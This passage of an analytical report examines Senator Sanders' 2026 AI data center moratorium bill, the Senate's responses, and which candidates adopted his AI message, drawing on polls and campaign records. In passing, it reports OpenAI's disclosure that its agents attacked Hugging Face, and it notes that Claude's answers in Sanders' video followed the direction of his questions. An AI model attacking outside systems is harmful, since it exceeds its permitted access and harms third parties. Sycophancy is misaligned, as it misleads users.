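Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill on March 25, two days after the letter about Bezos. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centers once it became law, including projects already under way. Existing data centers could keep running, so companies could still train new models with the computers they had. Sanders' office nevertheless described the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill would slow development by limiting the supply of computing power, with a greater effect the longer the halt lasted.

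The bill covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", which it does not define. It also covers any site with a capacity above 20 megawatts that can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cool its hardware with liquid. The second test does not mention AI, so a large liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting would presumably count too. But an inspector can check a building's power supply and cooling far more easily than what its computers are calculating.

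The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more further laws that met a long list of conditions:

- The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release, to ensure that they were safe and effective.
- Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, through policies to prevent job losses and to spread the companies' wealth.
- New data centers could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They would have to create union jobs and do without government subsidies, and the communities affected could reject them.

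One of those laws would also have to state that the moratorium was over. Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, 41 senators could have kept the halt in place for years, even if a majority wanted to end it. Sanders presumably saw this as leverage, since companies that wanted to build again would have had to lobby for the regulation he favored. The difficulty of ending the halt also gave senators who liked the safety review but not the conditions on labor or climate a good reason not to sign.

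The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers or large-scale AI training to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws covering everything on Sanders' list, so the ban would at first apply to American allies as well as China.

### Cosponsors, hearings, votes and replies

No other senator had cosponsored the bill by late August, according to LegiScan (2026), a service that tracks legislation. Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, two of the Senate's most left-wing Democrats, had not joined Sanders.

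Sanders had a little more support in the House. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill there in June with nine Democratic cosponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The official record of the House bill (2026) lists McGovern, Tlaib and Grijalva among them, and all three later signed the letter to Johnson. But nine cosponsors are about 4 percent of House Democrats, a share equal to about two members of the Senate's Democratic caucus, so the moratorium was a minority cause among Democrats in both chambers.

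His other major AI bill did no better. He released the text of the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. According to Roll Call (2026), the bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, giving the federal government a 50 percent share of the leading companies. A public fund would hold the stock, pay dividends to taxpayers and support education, health care and housing. Sanders' office valued the fund at $7 trillion.

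Sanders said he had discussed the bill with other senators, but it had no official cosponsors and he did not name any allies, Fortune reported. The day after the release, the bill still had no number and had not been assigned to a committee, according to Columbia Gorge News. The White House showed more interest in the general idea of a government stake in AI companies. Trump had said on June 5 that such a stake could be "a partnership with the American public", though he did not say how large it would be. Sanders had not spoken to the White House about his own plan.

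Neither bill appears to have had a hearing or a vote before August. The moratorium bill went to Cruz's commerce committee, and no later action is recorded. In early August PolicySoup (2026), another tracking site, listed no hearing, committee meeting or amendment for it. Committees don't act on most bills, especially those from the minority side, so the inaction is weak evidence that senators were ignoring Sanders in particular. The lack of cosponsors is stronger evidence, because a senator can cosponsor a bill without a chair's permission.

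Neither party's Senate leader appears to have replied publicly to Sanders' August letter. Sanders had complained in March that the Democratic leadership was not taking AI "anywhere near as seriously as it should", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

But other senators did answer Sanders, and they rejected his proposal. On the day Sanders announced the moratorium bill, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, said a moratorium "would be idiocy" (Axios, *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"*, 2026). John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, attacked the idea on X. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reported that most lawmakers of both parties had rejected a moratorium.

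### What other senators were doing about AI

The Senate's clearest vote on AI, held before Sanders introduced any of his AI bills, concerned state laws. With little federal regulation of AI, states had begun to write their own rules, and supporters of the industry wanted Congress to stop them. In 2025 Cruz championed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which Republicans put into President Trump's tax and spending bill, a budget bill exempt from the 60-vote rule.

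Most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas (no relation to the senator), wrote to Congress against the ban, PBS reported. So did parents whose children had died after being harmed online. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, worried that the ban would undermine state laws protecting children and privacy. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy.

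The deal collapsed during the long final round of votes on the bill. Blackburn then proposed removing the ban altogether, joined by Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Markey. According to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025), the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against. Since all 100 senators voted, Sanders was among the 99.

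The Senate was less united than the vote total suggests. Cruz voted to remove the ban he had promoted, as MeriTalk noted, presumably because he knew it had lost. Blackburn objected only to blocking state laws before Congress had passed national protections. The vote therefore did not settle whether Congress should ever block state laws. Obernolte's House proposal to block them for three years had a Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

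In September, Senate negotiators were drafting their own bill, which combined an override of state AI laws with a duty of care for AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also have let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This resembles Sanders' first condition for lifting his moratorium, which was federal approval of AI products before release. There is no evidence that the negotiators took the idea from him, and he would have had to accept the loss of state laws to get it.

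The Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled by the end of the month. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat working with him, said no committee would act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that a committee could take up a bill only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

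Other AI measures got as far as the Senate floor, where most of them failed:

| Date | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2025 | Remove the ten-year ban on state AI regulation from the tax and spending bill | Passed, 99–1 |
| September 2026 | House-passed bill on the energy costs of data centers | Democrats blocked it twice |
| September 29, 2026 | Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Cruz objected |
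| September 30, 2026 | Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes | Cruz objected |
| November 9, 2026 | Begin debate on an energy bill that would make data centers pay for their power and grid upgrades | Passed, 73–25 |

Warner had asked to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. He vowed to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A day later, Cruz blocked Blackburn's bill. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) described this as part of a long-running rift between the two Republicans over how to regulate AI.

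Democrats also blocked the House's bill on energy costs, saying it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. The bill that advanced in November was much broader and mainly meant to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects. The 25 votes against it, at least 21 of them from Democrats, therefore do not show that those senators wanted households to pay for data centers. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists Warren and Markey among the opponents.

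Hawley was the Republican closest to Sanders on data centers. In February 2026 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GRID Act, which would require data centers to have their own power sources so that their demand did not raise other customers' bills. In November, after his party's losses in the midterms, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to adopt a data center moratorium before they lost their majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). Eight months earlier Sanders had found no cosponsor for a moratorium. The election explains at least part of Hawley's change, but it is hard to say how much Sanders influenced it.

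### The objection about China

The senators who attacked the moratorium mostly talked about China. "A data center moratorium simply means China is going to move quicker", Warner told Axios. He also called it "a ridiculous premise" that anyone could put the AI genie back in the bottle. According to Fox News, Fetterman wrote that a moratorium was "China First" and that the country could have "appropriate guardrails in place without handing the win on AI to China". Members of the Trump administration agreed. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said a moratorium would be "a complete capitulation" to China, according to The Washington Times (2026). Before the April event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI".

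Sanders answered that both countries faced the same danger. In his February speech he had said that the United States should not race anyone to build "an AI that destroys the planet", because nobody should win that race. He wanted American and Chinese leaders to negotiate joint limits. In April he told reporters that if Trump could sit down with President Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could too. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) quoted him as saying that competition with China "does not mean that there should not be international cooperation" on safety. He pointed to earlier cooperation on nuclear weapons and pandemics.

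The disagreement depends on which danger matters more. If the main risk is that a rival government gets powerful AI that works as intended, then coming second is dangerous, and Warner is right to worry about every month of delay. But if the main risk is AI that nobody can control, there is no advantage in building it first, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to slow down. Both risks could be real, which is why a joint limit is attractive and a limit on only one country is hard to win support for.

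Sanders' answer works better as a case for negotiation than as a defense of his bill. The bill would have stopped American construction at once, without waiting for China to agree. Its findings cite Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as open to slowing down, but both had made their support conditional on other countries doing the same. The nuclear comparison also has a problem. The superpowers could count each other's missiles, but *Pacing the Frontier* said that the tools to verify an AI slowdown did not yet exist.

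The export ban partly answered Warner. It would have denied American chips to Chinese data centers while existing American data centers kept running, so China would not have caught up immediately. But the ban could not stop China from using chips made in China, and because the moratorium had no end date, the American lead would probably have shrunk over time.

Warner, at least, still wanted to regulate AI despite his objection. Six months after calling the moratorium idiocy, he tried to pass an AI safety bill on the Senate floor.

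### How much of Salon's claim holds

Galbraith was right that Sanders had almost no visible support in the Senate for his AI proposals. He had no cosponsors, and his own party's leaders did not help him. Senators also did not rush to take up the threat he had made in their name. In September Sanders was still trying to persuade them, and arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

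Senators rejected the moratorium openly and for a stated reason, so "ignored" is still the wrong word for their response to it. The word better fits their response to Sanders' warning about human extinction. Before August, most of the Senate's recorded work on AI dealt with children, privacy, electricity prices and the powers of the states, and his critics generally answered him on China without saying whether they thought AI could escape human control. That began to change in September, when senators were at least negotiating over a power to block unsafe models. *Bernie Sanders Has Had Enough of This Damn AI Apocalypse* (Novak, 2026) reported that Sanders was back on the floor on December 2, calling AI a "national emergency". Congress had still not passed a law to deal with it.

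## Whether candidates took up Sanders' message

Sanders found no cosponsors in the Senate, but Axios wrote on August 10 that he was raising the pressure on the AI industry before the elections and building on a "progressive playbook that is shaping how some candidates message around the issue". Axios did not name the candidates or describe the playbook.

Some candidates took up Sanders' message only if they said what he said and got it from him. Anyone can check the first condition against the candidates' plans. The second is harder to show, because a candidate who heard complaints about electricity bills at every campaign stop could have decided to attack data centers without Sanders' influence.

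By August, Sanders had called for a halt to data center construction, public ownership of half of the largest AI companies, protection for workers from mass job losses, and cooperation with China on safety. The letter added a call for a pause in AI development. Most candidates took up some of these demands and left out the rest.

### The playbook before the letter

Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*, published on May 29, comes closest to describing the strategy. It profiled five progressives who were openly challenging data centers and the AI industry's political spending. Four were in Congress, and the fifth, Graham Platner, was running for the Senate in Maine.

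| | Main ideas on AI in May 2026 | National data center moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders | Protection for workers, cooperation with China on safety | Wrote the Senate bill |
| Ocasio-Cortez | Investigations of data centers' effect on water, a bill against AI deepfakes | Led the effort in the House |
| Khanna | A program to hire a million people for public works and technology training | Stopped short of it |
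| Platner | No AI platform yet | Had not committed himself |
| Warren | Taxes on AI companies and data centers, investigations of their effect on electricity bills | Had not cosponsored it |

Ocasio-Cortez had held up jars of brown water at a congressional hearing, saying it came from Morgan County, Georgia, where Meta had built a data center. Khanna called data centers largely "extractive" but would not support a national moratorium. Axios considered that refusal his biggest break from Sanders.

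The five shared an opponent more than a policy. Axios listed no call for a pause in AI development by any of them, including Sanders. His call for one in August was a new part of the message, and candidates had not yet had time to adopt it.

Other Democrats were wary of the whole approach. In January, shortly before Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, was due to hold his first meeting with the leaders of a new party commission on AI, 11 advocacy groups complained that those leaders had deep ties to the technology industry. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) quoted an unnamed House aide who saw "equal political risk" in "taking the Bernie Sanders road where we just condemn data centers". But an adviser to a House progressive recommended Sanders' moratorium as a way to use voters' unease. Both evidently saw Sanders' position as a distinct strategy for Democrats,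 seven months before Axios wrote of a playbook.

Many candidates talked about AI without taking up Sanders' message. On February 13, Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* named four who had put AI at the center of their campaigns. Mallory McMorrow, running for the Senate in Michigan, wanted to ban cellphones in classrooms and stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Alex Bores, a House candidate in New York, had cosponsored a state safety law for the most advanced AI models. Evan Turnage in Mississippi was campaigning on how the government should regulate AI. Luke Bronin in Connecticut came closest to Sanders, with tax policies to spread the wealth from AI, though he also wanted to retrain workers and invest in education. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic strategist, told Axios that candidates were responding to parents' worries about screen time and mental health.

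### Platner and Jackson in Maine

Platner, an oyster farmer and combat veteran, had close ties to Sanders but very little policy on AI. Sanders campaigned with him over Memorial Day weekend and told the audience that the function of AI and robotics was "to replace human labor". On June 9, Platner won the Democratic primary with 71.9 percent of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Platner Doesn’t Commit to Data Center Moratorium, Calls AI ‘Utterly Terrifying’* (2026). His main opponent, Governor Janet Mills, had suspended her campaign on April 30, citing a lack of money.

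In an interview on May 9, Platner said the country had made no regulatory preparation for AI, which he found "utterly terrifying". He said he was working on a plan to slow its development, but he would not fully endorse the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill because it "can't be a moratorium for the sake of being a moratorium". The energy plan he had released the day before proposed to stop electricity price increases but did not mention a moratorium (Cama and Colman, 2026, *Graham Platner targets fuel tax, Big Oil in energy plan*). At a town hall, he said he would break up the big technology companies and that Google and Palantir "wouldn't exist" if he had his way, according to *Maine’s Platner* in the conservative Washington Free Beacon. That position is closer to Warren's long campaign against Big Tech than to anything in Sanders' AI bills.

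Platner formally left the race on July 10 after a former partner accused him of rape, which he denies (Miller, 2026, *Graham Platner makes it official in Maine*). He does not appear to have published an AI platform by then. He was no longer running when Sanders wrote to the companies, so he cannot have been one of the candidates whose message Sanders was shaping in August.

Democratic delegates replaced Platner on July 25 with Troy Jackson, a logger and former president of the state senate, according to ABC7's *Maine Democrats choose new nominee to face US Sen. Susan Collins* (2026). Our Revolution, a progressive group Sanders founded, had backed Platner and moved its support to Jackson, according to Associated Press' *Troy Jackson gains momentum to replace Platner as Democrats' Senate candidate* (2026).

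Jackson already had an AI plan, "Agency over AI", from an unsuccessful run for governor. *Gubernatorial candidates have competing visions for AI use in Maine* (Pendharkar, 2026) described its main provisions. Any major employer that attributed mass layoffs to AI would lose all its state contracts and tax breaks. Schools could not routinely use AI in classrooms or for homework. Jackson also promised to regulate data centers within his first 100 days, and said he would have signed the temporary state ban on them that Mills vetoed.

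Like Sanders, Jackson worried about layoffs. But Sanders warns that AI will actually replace workers, while Jackson wanted to stop companies from using AI "as cover for throwing workers out on the street", which a company could do even if its AI replaced nobody.

Kail (2026) reports in *How Susan Collins and other Maine politicians are responding to dire AI warnings* that Jackson, as the Senate nominee, treated AI as a matter of protecting workers, while the Republican incumbent, Susan Collins, called for more federal oversight. In a debate on October 13, Jackson said he was "not really supportive of data centers" but that they might be something "we have to deal with". Collins replied that she and Jackson were "not that far apart". Neither Jackson's June plan nor his reported debate answers mention a halt to AI development.

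Maine voters largely opposed new data centers, but Jackson gained little from their opposition. Stanton's *Susan Collins vs. Troy Jackson on AI Data Centers* reports a September *New York Times*/Siena poll of 619 voters, in which 66 percent opposed building data centers in the United States and 29 percent were in favor. Asked which candidate would handle the issue better, 41 percent chose Jackson and 39 percent chose Collins, a gap well inside the 5.4-point margin of error.

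### El-Sayed in Michigan

Abdul El-Sayed, a former public health official, gives Axios' claim its best support. Sanders endorsed him, and El-Sayed eventually adopted every major part of Sanders' program on AI, in each case after Sanders or at about the same time:

| Proposal | Sanders | El-Sayed |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on new data centers | December 2025 | Days before the August 4 primary |
| Public ownership of half of the largest AI companies | Early June 2026 | June 2026 |
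| Pause in AI development | August 10, 2026 | September 10, 2026 |

El-Sayed was slow to support the data center moratorium. In January he published "terms of engagement" for data centers, his conditions for building them. Planet Detroit (2026) reported that he wanted residents to have a say and the projects to protect water supplies and keep energy affordable. In June no candidate for the Michigan seat supported a national moratorium, according to the news site Bridge Michigan. He told the site that wealthy corporations would keep pursuing projects even with a moratorium, and that communities needed the federal government to set a minimum standard.

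El-Sayed's position hardened over the summer. *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (Keith, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Oracle broke ground in June on a $56 billion data center complex in Saline Township, and that El-Sayed held a rally in front of it two months later. He told the crowd that officials could not approve any more such projects "until we have federal-level guardrails". Days before the primary, he called for state and federal moratoriums, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026).

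El-Sayed said he got the issue from voters. He told Semafor that it caught his attention in December, when he met a "level of ferocity and anger" he had not seen before. Sanders endorsed a national moratorium the same month, so the timing doesn't rule out his influence. But if El-Sayed had been following Sanders on data centers, he probably wouldn't have waited until the end of July.

*First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026), the AI plan Abdul El-Sayed's campaign released on June 29, adopts Sanders' public wealth fund by name and would pay every American an annual dividend from it. El-Sayed also wanted a tax on automation to pay for education and longer unemployment benefits, an agency to test advanced models before release, and a treaty with authority to "pause dangerous development". At that point, he did not propose using that authority immediately.

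Abdul El-Sayed's campaign, Abdul for U.S. Senate, said in *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform* (2026) that he was going "one step further" than Sanders and was the first Senate candidate to propose public control of AI. Sanders had already proposed that the government use its shares and "an equal representation on each company's board" to block harmful decisions. El-Sayed went only slightly further, proposing that the public choose half of the board members plus one. The extra seat would matter because it would give the public a majority, which could make decisions as well as block them.

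He had good reason to want more than stock. He asked Bridge Michigan to imagine what happens if "the public owns half the stock" and nobody enforces the safety requirements. A government that owned half the stock would also profit when the companies grew quickly, which could make it a more lenient regulator.

El-Sayed won the August 4 primary against Representative Haley Stevens, who had not proposed limiting data centers. McMorrow, who had already dropped out, had also campaigned on the dangers of AI. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* called her agenda, which included independent safety reviews of AI models, unusually detailed. Her spokesman had criticized "slogans or purity tests". Michigan Democrats therefore also heard about catastrophic risk from a candidate outside Sanders' circle.

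The primary could not test Sanders' call for a pause, because he made it six days later. El-Sayed endorsed a pause on September 10, saying that AI "could mean the demise of humanity", according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). The next day he spoke about "existential risk" to students at Michigan State University, according to Roth's *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI* (2026). He had already told Bridge Michigan in June, two months before Sanders' letter, that AI could "cause human demise".

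El-Sayed's campaign plan of October 13, *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), goes beyond the letter. It proposes freezing the training and release of the most powerful AI systems and permanently banning superintelligence. El-Sayed writes that the plan builds on a bill by Sanders and Casar and goes further "where the bill stops".

His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, dismissed such fears as "fearmongering", according to El-Sayed's campaign. In the spring Rogers had praised AI's promise for medicine and manufacturing and told the country to "lead the charge or fall behind", but by late August he supported a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Both nominees now supported a temporary halt to construction, the first item in Sanders' program, but they disagreed about the belief behind his letter, that AI itself was dangerous.

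### Hong in Wisconsin

Francesca Hong, a state representative and democratic socialist, built her campaign for governor around a data center moratorium. Her January 6 plan, CONTROL-ALT-DELETE, proposed a statewide halt to data center construction, an end to corporate tax breaks, new environmental rules and protection against higher electricity rates (Hong Campaign, 2026). She said little about the danger of AI escaping human control, and her halt was milder than Sanders' because it exempted projects already under way.

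At a June debate among six Democrats, Hong supported a one-year moratorium and the other five opposed it, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. Asked where the idea came from, she told Semafor that she "just knew that people were pissed" and that rural voters had wanted to know how to stop the facilities. A July poll put her 22 points ahead.

Hong's rivals objected to a moratorium on practical grounds. David Crowley, the Milwaukee County executive, said a statewide moratorium would take the choice away from communities that wanted a data center. Kelda Roys, a state senator, compared Hong's moratorium bill, which had nine cosponsors in the state assembly, with a bill regulating data centers, which had 49. "You tell me which one's going to pass first," she said.

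Hong lost the August 11 primary to Crowley by less than a percentage point, or roughly 4,000 votes according to NOTUS's *Data Centers Are Defining the Wisconsin Governor’s Race*. Her defeat is weak evidence of how voters felt about data centers, because the last days of the race focused on other issues. The Intercept's *Francesca Hong’s Loss in Wisconsin is a Win for AI Data Centers* (2026) described a furor over old posts in which Hong had criticized Thanksgiving. Crowley had also argued that she could not win in November because "people don't like socialists".

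The results in Michigan and Wisconsin are also hard to treat as a referendum on Sanders. Axios' *Bernie's revolution gets a test run for 2028 in Michigan and Wisconsin* reports that Republican groups tried to help both Hong and El-Sayed in their primaries, apparently because the groups thought they would be easier to beat. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had endorsed only El-Sayed, although Axios treated both races as tests of Sanders-style populism. Hong said she had not asked for their support.

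Sanders does not seem to have chosen his allies by their position on data centers. He campaigned with Platner, who would not commit to a moratorium, and endorsed El-Sayed at least two months before El-Sayed called for one. Hong campaigned on a moratorium from January but did not get Sanders' endorsement.

### The 2028 presidential contenders

On August 23, two weeks after the letter, Axios (2026) published the answers it had received from Democrats who might run for president in 2028. It had asked nearly 20 of them whether they supported Sanders' call for AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control," whether they backed a moratorium on data centers, and whether they worried that regulation could make the United States lose the AI race.

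None of the contenders embraced Sanders' proposal, and only one directly answered the question about it. About half did not respond, including former Vice President Kamala Harris, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and former Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg.

The question used one of the mildest phrases in the letter. Few voters want machines that humans cannot control, and a contender could have agreed with the phrase without specifying what it required, but no one said yes. Almost no one criticized Sanders either, and not answering a reporter is weak evidence of opposition. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, suspected that many of the contenders were waiting for the midterm results.

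Sanders' closest allies did not endorse his demand for an AI pause. Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her work on the data center moratorium and declined to comment on halting the technology. Khanna supported a pause on data center construction in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, a change from his position in May. On AI itself, he said that he had talked with Pope Leo and that the technology should follow the principles of the pope's first encyclical on AI. He and Ocasio-Cortez were the only contenders who expressed support for any kind of halt to data center construction.

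Others talked about costs instead. The offices of Senators Chris Van Hollen of Maryland and Cory Booker of New Jersey cited a bill to make data centers pay for their own energy. Carlson thought the whole field "overly cautious" and asked what would happen if Vice President JD Vance became the first major presidential candidate besides Ocasio-Cortez to support a data center moratorium.

### What a pause would be for

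Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, was the only contender to offer any criticism, and evidently the only one to answer directly. "A pause is fine", he told Axios, "but then what?" He said the real question was how to use the time a pause would provide.

Emanuel himself suggested faster permits and requiring technology companies to pay for power grid upgrades. These measures concern data centers and would do nothing about machines that humans cannot control. He had either conflated a pause in data center construction with a pause in AI development or chosen the one that was easier to discuss. Still, his question applies at least as much to a pause in AI development as to a construction halt, because a company that stops for six months and then resumes as before has only delayed the danger by six months.

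Sanders does not say in his letter what lawmakers should do during the pause. His data center bill would give them some direction, because it sets conditions for restarting construction. Brookings, a Washington think tank, made a similar point about local data center moratoriums, saying they work only if officials use them to gather data, make projects more transparent and bring industry and residents together.

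The researchers most worried about superintelligence would use the time differently. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios in July that delay "gives society more time to prepare" and to solve the problems superintelligence brings. He and five others had just published a plan for slowing down. One of them, Thomas Larsen, said they wanted development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

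El-Sayed's October plan is the most complete reply from a politician on Sanders' side. During the pause, the government would write safety rules and set up an independent agency with power to inspect laboratories and block releases. The pause would end only after independent scientists certified that AI was safe.

The certificate is the weak point of El-Sayed's proposal, because he gives two different conditions for ending the freeze. In one passage, the freeze would last until "real safety rules and enforcement" exist, which a government could achieve in a few years. In another, he wants guardrails that ensure "all risks to human safety are eliminated", a condition that no car or medicine meets and that would make the pause permanent. He also doesn't explain how the scientists would decide. They would have the same inconclusive tests that contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge.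 The pause would be an obvious time to develop better tests, but somebody would have to fund and do the work.

Emanuel's objection is therefore strong against the letter but weaker against El-Sayed's version of it. It is also not an argument against a pause. A pause would be worth having even before anyone had finished the plan if the companies were close to building something they could not control.

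### Criticism from the left

Some on the left thought Sanders was worrying about the wrong dangers. *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI* (Marx, 2026), published in *The Nation* on July 15, argued that Sanders was repeating the industry's exaggerations, while Ocasio-Cortez listened to experts and to people whom AI had already harmed. Paris Marx, who wrote a book on data centers, supported the moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had proposed together but objected to Sanders' reasons for it.

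Marx argues that AI companies say their products will eliminate vast numbers of jobs, transform society and perhaps turn on humanity, because such claims make the products sound powerful and draw attention away from present harms. Marx calls chatbots "autocomplete on steroids", a phrase taken from the writer Ted Chiang, and says they match a prompt to patterns in their data without understanding it. For Marx, the real harms are addiction, isolation, chatbots that coach people toward suicide, and sexual deepfakes. Marx argues that politicians who believe the companies' claims will write policy for a technology that doesn't exist.

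Some of this criticism is fair. In March Sanders released a nine-minute video of himself questioning Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about privacy, democracy and his moratorium. As Marx noted, the answers followed the direction of the questions. Chatbots tend to agree with the people who use them, so Claude's opinion of the moratorium should carry very little weight. Marx also warned that employers were using AI as an excuse for layoffs they wanted to make anyway. If so, Jackson's penalty for companies that blame AI for mass layoffs is a better remedy than some of Sanders' proposals.

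But within a week, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which weakened the central claim that loss of control is an industry story. The intrusion matters just as much to Hugging Face whether or not the agents understand anything in Marx's sense.

Companies' motive to exaggerate what they sell also does not fully explain the warnings. Bengio and Hinton make the same warnings without a chatbot to sell, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for the means to slow their own employers down. The warnings were also leading to proposals against the companies' interests, including taking half of their stock and halting their work.

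Marx also overstates the contrast with Ocasio-Cortez. She had warned about chatbots encouraging delusions and about a financial bubble, and she had worked on behalf of deepfake victims. But the moratorium bill, including its findings on slowing AI down, is hers as much as Sanders'. Her office's silence about the August letter suggests that she had doubts about a pause, but it doesn't show that she shared Marx's view of the technology. A single law could also address both present and future harms. An agency that tests models before release could check whether they encourage suicide as well as whether they can break into computers.

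### Which parts spread

Candidates took up the data center halt more widely than anything else Sanders proposed, but it was also the proposal on which he influenced them least. Mikie Sherrill in New Jersey and Abigail Spanberger in Virginia had attacked data centers in winning campaigns for governor in 2025, before Sanders endorsed a moratorium. His strategist, Faiz Shakir, told Semafor that October that "the people are way ahead of the politicians". By the summer of 2026, Republicans who had no wish to imitate Sanders were also calling for moratoriums. He may have made a national ban easier to propose, but El-Sayed and Hong both credited voters.

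Nearly all Democrats were concerned about jobs, and that concern was just as hard to trace to Sanders. Stevens, who disagreed with El-Sayed on data centers and public ownership, also said that preventing AI from eliminating Michigan jobs was one of her main goals. Brookings' *Democratic insurgents are winning on economics, not culture* (2026) attributed that year's progressive victories to working-class populism in general and did not mention AI. It also counted nearly as many defeats as victories among the candidates Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had endorsed, so following Sanders was not guaranteed to win a candidate votes.

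Public ownership of AI companies was clearly Sanders' idea, and few candidates supported it. El-Sayed's campaign called him "one of the only" Senate candidates in the country to do so. The pause in development won even less support in the weeks after the letter. None of the contenders for 2028 endorsed it, and El-Sayed did so only in September, after he had secured the nomination.

Axios' sentence is accurate because it refers only to "some candidates", and El-Sayed openly borrowed from Sanders. The evidence suggests that most of the others were responding to the same voter anger about the buildings, the noise and the electricity bills. A candidate could satisfy those voters without taking a position on whether humans might lose control of AI.

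## How data centers became the AI issue of the campaign

Voters angry about a data center could often fight it through local government. A developer needs land, water, a power connection and usually a local permit, so opponents can fill a council meeting and, if they lose, vote out the council. In Festus, Missouri, four council members lost their seats after supporting a $6 billion data center. In rural North Carolina, David Batts, a Vietnam War veteran, warned the county commissioners who had approved a data center near his home that "we will primary you." He then unseated a four-term incumbent (Mathur and Sharma, *Data centers are expensive, unpopular*, 2026).

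Only AI companies or the federal government could pause AI development. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that people who find it hard to fight AI itself have turned to fighting data centers, where local rules give them some power.

The complaints were also easy to put in an advertisement. Opponents talked about electricity bills, water, noise, pollution, lost farmland and secretive deals. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Brookings cites, 77 percent of respondents worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates. Tax breaks made the electricity bills harder to accept. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) reports that Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers has reached about $1.9 billion and that Texas gives up more than $1 billion a year.

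Data centers became a campaign issue quickly. In the spring, Navigator Research found that most people had heard little or nothing about new data centers. By August, candidates in at least 45 states mentioned AI on their campaign websites, and they wrote far more about data centers than about any other AI policy, according to a *Washington Post* count cited in Desjardins and Anderson's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*.

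### What pollsters asked

In a Fox News poll published on July 27, 70 percent of voters opposed building data centers in their area to support AI, and 30 percent were in favor. Opponents cited energy use, water use and pollution, according to *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers* (Balara, 2026). Only 40 percent of Republicans were in favor, and 46 percent of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement. Six weeks earlier, 67 percent of voters were opposed, as Fox News reported in *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. The June poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so the rise may be chance.

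Two longer survey series show opposition growing. University of Pennsylvania surveys found that opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). In September 2025, Heatmap, a climate news company, found 44 percent of the public for data centers and 42 percent against. By mid-August 2026, 75 percent opposed one near their community, according to TechRadar (2026), and 61 percent were strongly opposed, according to Common Dreams.

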